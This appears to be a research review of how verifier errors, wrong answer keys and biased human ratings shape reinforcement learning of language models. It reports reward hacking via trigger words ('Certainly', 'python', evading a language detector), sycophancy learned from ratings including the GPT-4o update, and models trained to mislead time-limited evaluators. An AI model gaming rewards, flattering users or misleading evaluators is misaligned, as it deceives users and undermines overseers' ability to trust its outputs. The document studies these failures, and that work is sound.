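In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared several kinds of verifier error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact verifier is easy to build for this task, so they could add chosen errors and still measure true accuracy. They trained the pretrained models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which at first got about a fifth of the sums right. At each of 500 steps, a model wrote four responses to each of 64 problems. No problem appeared twice, so memorizing answers couldn't help.

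The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
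| Rejects right answers that lack this mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts when J is positive. That description fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. J also didn't fully determine how much the errors hurt performance. It is 0.5 in both 50% conditions, but false positives hurt Qwen more and false negatives hurt OLMo more.

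Systematic false negatives were also fairly harmless. When the verifier rejected right answers with the formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response written in English, which at first included nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But models can't get around every such error. If a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the model gets no useful signal on that subject.

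Systematic false positives did much more damage. If the right answer is 79.637, a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. With this kind of error, the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50 of training. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model had almost no differences in reward to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

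With the trigger word "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. With the other trigger word, "python", they wrote Python code, which they had no way to run, and then made up a number.

### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

To explain this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, computed with the true rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

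Suppose a fifth of a large group of responses are right. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.4, so a right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one has −0.5. If responses with a certain phrase are right 30% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are right only 15% of the time, the conditional advantage is −0.125.

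The team collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's responses and trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of these models show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
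| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct work, until the verifier accepted nearly everything and learning stalled. If a phrase had a negative conditional advantage but was common enough at the start, the model still learned to rely on it. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt's instructions without answering. If such a phrase was rarer, the model learned to do the sums before it learned to exploit the phrase, and the phrase disappeared.

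Measuring only the verifier's initial error rate would therefore have revealed little difference between "to the result" and "reason step by". When the team halved the tolerance for near misses, so that the verifier accepted only near misses that were too high or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors at the start but left the models less accurate. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

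The same flaw can also affect two models differently. A small Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" on these problems, so it learned as well as with a perfect verifier. But verifiers that accepted near misses made this model worse at nearly every setting, while they only stalled the others.

Whether the models exploited the trick also depended on how reliably it worked. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, perhaps because they were soon right more than half the time and so earned more by solving the problems. When it earned the reward 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy collapsed, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

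The main results held for two other training algorithms and for a model with 32 billion parameters, but they all come from one arithmetic task with artificial flaws. Developers would also find it hard to use conditional advantage as a warning, because they would need to know the trigger and have correct answers for a sample of responses.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

An accurate verifier can still reward the wrong response if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models learn well from wrong answers. For each mathematics problem, the key gave a model's answer that a checking program had marked wrong. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases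 the program hadn't recognized the right answer in a different form.

They used stronger models to list all valid answers and compare them with the answer key, then checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, was 9.0 points lower after training on these than after training on correct answers. The loss was 8.5 to 10 points on problems from two competitions. Training on wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

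The model's average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with the wrong answer key as with the right one, because the wrong key contained answers the model already tended to give. Training on the wrong key still raised its average accuracy with one attempt per problem, but when it had several attempts, the share of problems it solved fell by up to 6.1 percentage points.

This only weakly supports literal loss optimization. The model learned to match wrong answers on the training problems, but mistakes on unrelated problems share no simple rule that it could apply to new problems. An answer key with one consistent mistake, such as always rounding down, would be a better test.

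Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes, using BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query that people wrote to answer it. The researchers went through 600 of these pairs and corrected 372, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected queries than on the originals, on a test set whose errors had also been corrected. That is a large difference, but much smaller than one might fear when most of the original answers were wrong.

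### Studies that found more tolerance

Other researchers concluded that RLVR copes well with errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were reversed, the model learned nothing, as expected when J is zero.

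These results conflict less than they seem to. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered scores by 3.8 points. When half of Zhu and Kang's answer key was wrong, models trained with five supposedly more robust algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than a model trained on correct answers. The models and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the drops are similar in size.

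The errors also differ in how they distribute reward. Reversing the rewards for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, so the updates push the model toward many different answers and partly cancel, much as they do with evenly spread wrong labels. In Zhu and Kang's data, all the reward for a question goes to one wrong answer that the model already favors.

Tolerance of random errors also varies a lot. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. The models in that study were trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and either condition can turn slower learning into a lasting loss.

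### Gains from random rewards

Training can improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each response with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models, the Qwen model's accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points with random rewards and other weak or false ones.

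Every policy earns 0.5 on average under these rewards, so we can't predict what the model will learn by assuming that it literally optimizes its loss. The gains must come from the model's existing abilities and the details of the training procedure. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often worked through problems by writing code it couldn't run. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't, and training raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%. Writing code helped this model, but it ruined accuracy in the arithmetic experiment.

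A 2026 revision attributes the change to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore make random rewards favor whatever the model already does most.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the ordinary random pushes are at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. In their experiments, the Qwen model often improved with clipping switched off. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6%, before training became unstable. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong responses that could earn a reward by luck.

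That explanation may account for why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but it doesn't show where an improvement would come from. Under the paper's formula, coin-flip rewards make correct responses neither more nor less likely on average, however accurate the model is.

A third explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying layers inside the models that are involved in a switch from reasoning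 to recalling memorized answers.

Part of the gain may also be an artifact of a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it back to that level. Sampling settings can matter as much. Before any training, the small Qwen model in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues got 20.6% of sums right at the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% when its output was less random.

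However, seeing the test in advance can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied random rewards to saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions gained almost nothing. One later version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but the gain came from four of those runs, which reached 59.0–77.5%. Across 12 late versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

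The team also trained two versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average with one set of responses and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The accuracy of the responses therefore can't fully explain the gains. In another test, the questions were random tokens, but the prompt still contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem. Some runs improved greatly, but none did when the instructions were also missing. Mao and colleagues conclude that random training can help a model use skills it already has, though they allow that the model may only learn to produce its answers more reliably.

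The choice of prompts may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) reports that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow area in which the model is already good, but that random rewards on a broad mix of prompts make the model's output more random and reduce its abilities.

Researchers still dispute the cause, but none of these explanations implies that a model trained on evaluators' mistakes will avoid learning them. Random rewards contain no consistent mistake for a model to learn.

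### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Some developers train models without an answer key, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time, one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and a different wrong answer in each of its other responses. If responses are rewarded for matching the most common answer, 85% of the rewards are correct, because those other responses are wrong and earn nothing. Training on this problem still pushes the model toward the wrong answer, since right responses never earn a reward and about a tenth of wrong ones do.

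In the study by Zuo and colleagues, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model had probably seen some of the problems before. Longer training on larger datasets usually fails. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's average reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems after training and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, although their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

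Supplying correct answers from outside for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Which corrections work on which errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger tend to do limited or gradual damage.

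Some natural errors are of this kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined code tests that accept some wrong programs. It reports that these tests raised the model's reward during training by 8.4 points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems, and that the undeserved rewards didn't grow over 800 steps. Each flaw in the tests probably applied to only a few problems, so the model found no trick that worked everywhere. Using models as judges is riskier, since several studies found that training against them can produce worthless responses that the judge approves.

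Researchers have usually tested each remedy on only one kind of error.

| Remedy | Errors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for estimated error rates | Random errors and rejected formats | 31.2% accuracy instead of 20.4% with rejected formats; gains of 1–7 points with real verifiers |
| The same correction with the true error rates | A model's own mistakes in the answer key | No consistent gain |
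| Asking a second verifier about rejected answers | Natural false negatives | Gains of 2.6–2.8 points |
| Correcting the answer key | Human mistakes in database queries | Gains of 5.7–12.1 points |
| Using an exact verifier at some steps | Near misses and trigger words | One step in ten turns a plateau into a delay; preventing collapse takes one in two |

The second row comes from Zhu and Kang, who tried this correction and four algorithms meant to stabilize training. With half of the answers in the key wrong, none of the five beat the standard algorithm by more than two points on every benchmark. In this data, the chance of an error also depended on the question, which the correction doesn't allow for.

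The last row comes from Egashira and colleagues. In most cases, the exact verifier didn't stop the models from using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct work, which satisfied both verifiers.

Large gains in a verifier's accuracy sometimes produce only small gains in the trained model. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard checking program but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi found just seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

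## Evidence from models trained on human ratings

No automatic verifier can check whether advice is sound or a summary is good, so developers train chatbots on people's judgments. They call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of posts from the website Reddit. People read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single score r for each summary, then trained on these choices with the loss

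−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning changed the policy so that its summaries scored higher, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Errors by raters and errors by reward models

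A bad response can get a high score because raters approve of responses like it, or because the reward model fails to match the raters. More data helps the reward model match the raters. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, their reward model got about 1.1 percentage points better at predicting raters' choices. But if the raters share a systematic error, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately also reproduces that error more accurately.

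When a reward model disagrees with a human rater, it can be hard to tell which one is wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that the rater had rejected. Where the reward model disagreed with the rater both before and after training on HH-RLHF, a separate language model agreed with the rater on only 34% of pairs, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed with the rater both times. Some of the mismatches may therefore be rater mistakes that the reward model didn't learn.

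Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in this dataset with the scores of eight other reward models. All eight contradicted the rater on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven did so on another 18.7%. Three people then judged a sample again. Of the cases where most of them and all eight models disagreed with the original label, the team classed 64% as clear mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, but the rater preferred a response that suggested board games again.

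An audit of this kind mostly finds isolated slips and will miss a mistake that the raters, the reward models and the new annotators all make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose checking whether stressful working conditions shift many raters' choices in the same direction, which would be one source of shared error. Averaging over more raters wouldn't remove such a shift. They have a hypothesis and a protocol but no results yet.

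### Two early cases

The best-known early example of a policy exploiting its raters comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Evaluators watched video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators' error was systematic, because anyone watching from that angle would have had trouble judging depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. None of the noise-robust losses can improve what evaluators see.

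Stiennon and colleagues showed the other kind of error. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With light training, the raters liked the policies' summaries more. With further training, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell.

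This experiment can't reveal errors that the raters share, because the raters' choices were the standard of quality. If the policy had learned to write summaries that fooled the raters, they would have chosen its summaries more often, and the researchers would have recorded an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues did compare the raters' judgments with their own. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This suggests that the raters weren't careless, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to both groups.

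The two errors can mix when summaries differ in length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model therefore favoured length more than people did. But raters also seem to have rewarded length somewhat. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, their best policy won 65% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, down about five percentage points. Whether the raters were wrong to reward length depends on how long a summary should be.

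### Sycophancy in the ratings

Researchers have traced sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth, further from ratings to behavior than any other systematic error. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

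"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters encourage flattery, using 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses. A six-point effect changes the majority's choice only when two responses are otherwise close, so these data show a bias toward flattery but don't show that raters usually prefer it to truth.

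A second test used 266 common misconceptions. Paid workers without internet access chose between a truthful response that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive, sycophantic one that agreed with the user. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. For the hardest ones, the preference model (a reward model) behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. When the truthful response corrected the user without explaining why, the sycophantic one scored higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

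Agreeing with a user isn't always a mistake, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) classified users' claims by whether they were valid before measuring how much raters liked agreement. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

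| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is thus harmless, since it concerns users who are right. The serious exception is that visitors to Chatbot Arena favored agreement most when a user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn from a dataset full of valid claims that agreement is rewarded in general. Sycophancy could then arise even if every rating were correct, because the reward model generalized wrongly.

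### When training amplifies the raters' bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in the ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. They assume, as in the earlier example of a mistaken judge, that training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

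E[e^(βr) | agrees] > E[e^(βr) | corrects],

where E is the average over the starting model's responses of each kind. In words, agreeing responses must get a larger boost on average than corrections. When β is small, which means light training, it is usually enough to compare the average scores:

E[r | agrees] > E[r | corrects].

This second condition depends on the raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model matches the raters perfectly, agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when the average of log[P/(1 − P)] over all such pairs is above zero.

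Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time. Four in five of its agreeing responses are tactful, and raters prefer them to any correction 70% of the time. The rest are crude flattery, which raters prefer only 1% of the time. The average is

0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24,

so light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training reverses this, because the tactful responses have the highest scores of all. Agreement rises to 65% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5. A developer who tested the model after light training would have seen sycophancy falling.

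Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to test the link between scores and behavior. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they chose the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The test started from the reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters.

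They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. This requires a detector that reliably spots such agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. They also suspect that ratings are more biased when people judge answers to their own questions, because these raters may hold the misconceptions in their questions. The Chatbot Arena figures are consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

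### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy also appeared in a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

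The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If OpenAI's explanation is right, users' ratings pushed the model towards sycophancy while the rest of the reward pushed against it, and the outcome depended on their relative weights.

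OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the new model's sycophancy. The model did well in a trial with a small group of users, but the results were partly based on thumbs-up clicks, the same feedback that had entered the reward. The trial was therefore like a validation set with the same errors as the training set. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy.

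### Models that became more convincing

To test whether training makes a model better at fooling people, researchers need correct answers that the evaluators don't have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and the team paid them more for correct judgments.

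The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple tests that evaluators tend to write. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

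| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators' accuracy was close to chance before the model was trained and below chance afterward. The low starting accuracy suggests how hard it is to check a long passage in three minutes. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

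These figures would be among the best evidence for the worry in item 20, but a later review casts doubt on them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

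The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, and the review doesn't change that. But it is now in doubt whether ordinary training would produce such models, and the numbers shouldn't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Corrupting the preference labels

Researchers can also study rater errors by adding them on purpose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the HH-RLHF pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured signal by the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly, barely changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's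 accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

The formula for the ideal predictor explains most of this. If raters only slightly prefer one response, swapping a random share ε of labels multiplies the ideal margin by about 1 − 2ε. The margin halves when 25% of labels are swapped, which lies between Wu's two figures. As in the MNIST experiments, accuracy should fall little until wrong labels are about as common as right ones.

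Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two non-random ways. Swapping labels on the closest pairs did more damage than random swaps and nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest pairs did less damage and left the signal largely intact. Real raters are probably more likely to err on close pairs, so tests with random swaps may make reward models look more robust to rating errors than they are.

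Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, yet their scores still rose with the number of responses available. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so this experiment, like the summarization study, can't detect errors already in those labels.

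In a separate test, 50 people compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch mistakes, though it doesn't show that 91% of ratings are arbitrary.

### Which part of the training is responsible

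A deployed chatbot's flattery is not enough to show that raters taught it to flatter users. Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so its pretraining text or its fine-tuning on example answers probably contributed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. In a separate test, using the preference model from that training to choose the best of several responses reduced two forms. The preference model had also learned partly from another AI model's judgments, which makes it even harder to attribute the effect to human raters.

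Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied two causes of inappropriate agreement that don't require human raters. They trained a small Llama model with a language model as judge, using grading instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they played them down. The team had picked values likely to raise agreement; among randomly chosen values, some raised it and others lowered it. In a test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

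OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has the same limitation. The company called it an early assessment and said that several changes, including one involving the model's memory of its users, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have contributed to the behavior. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only the thumbs-up reward removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behavior came from that reward.

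Even if ratings cause a model to agree with users, researchers can't tell from ordinary conversations whether it learned to agree or to predict what raters will approve of. To find out, they would have to test it where agreement would displease the raters, or where a response could fool the raters in a way that no training example did. The correct answers for these tests would have to come from a source other than the same raters.
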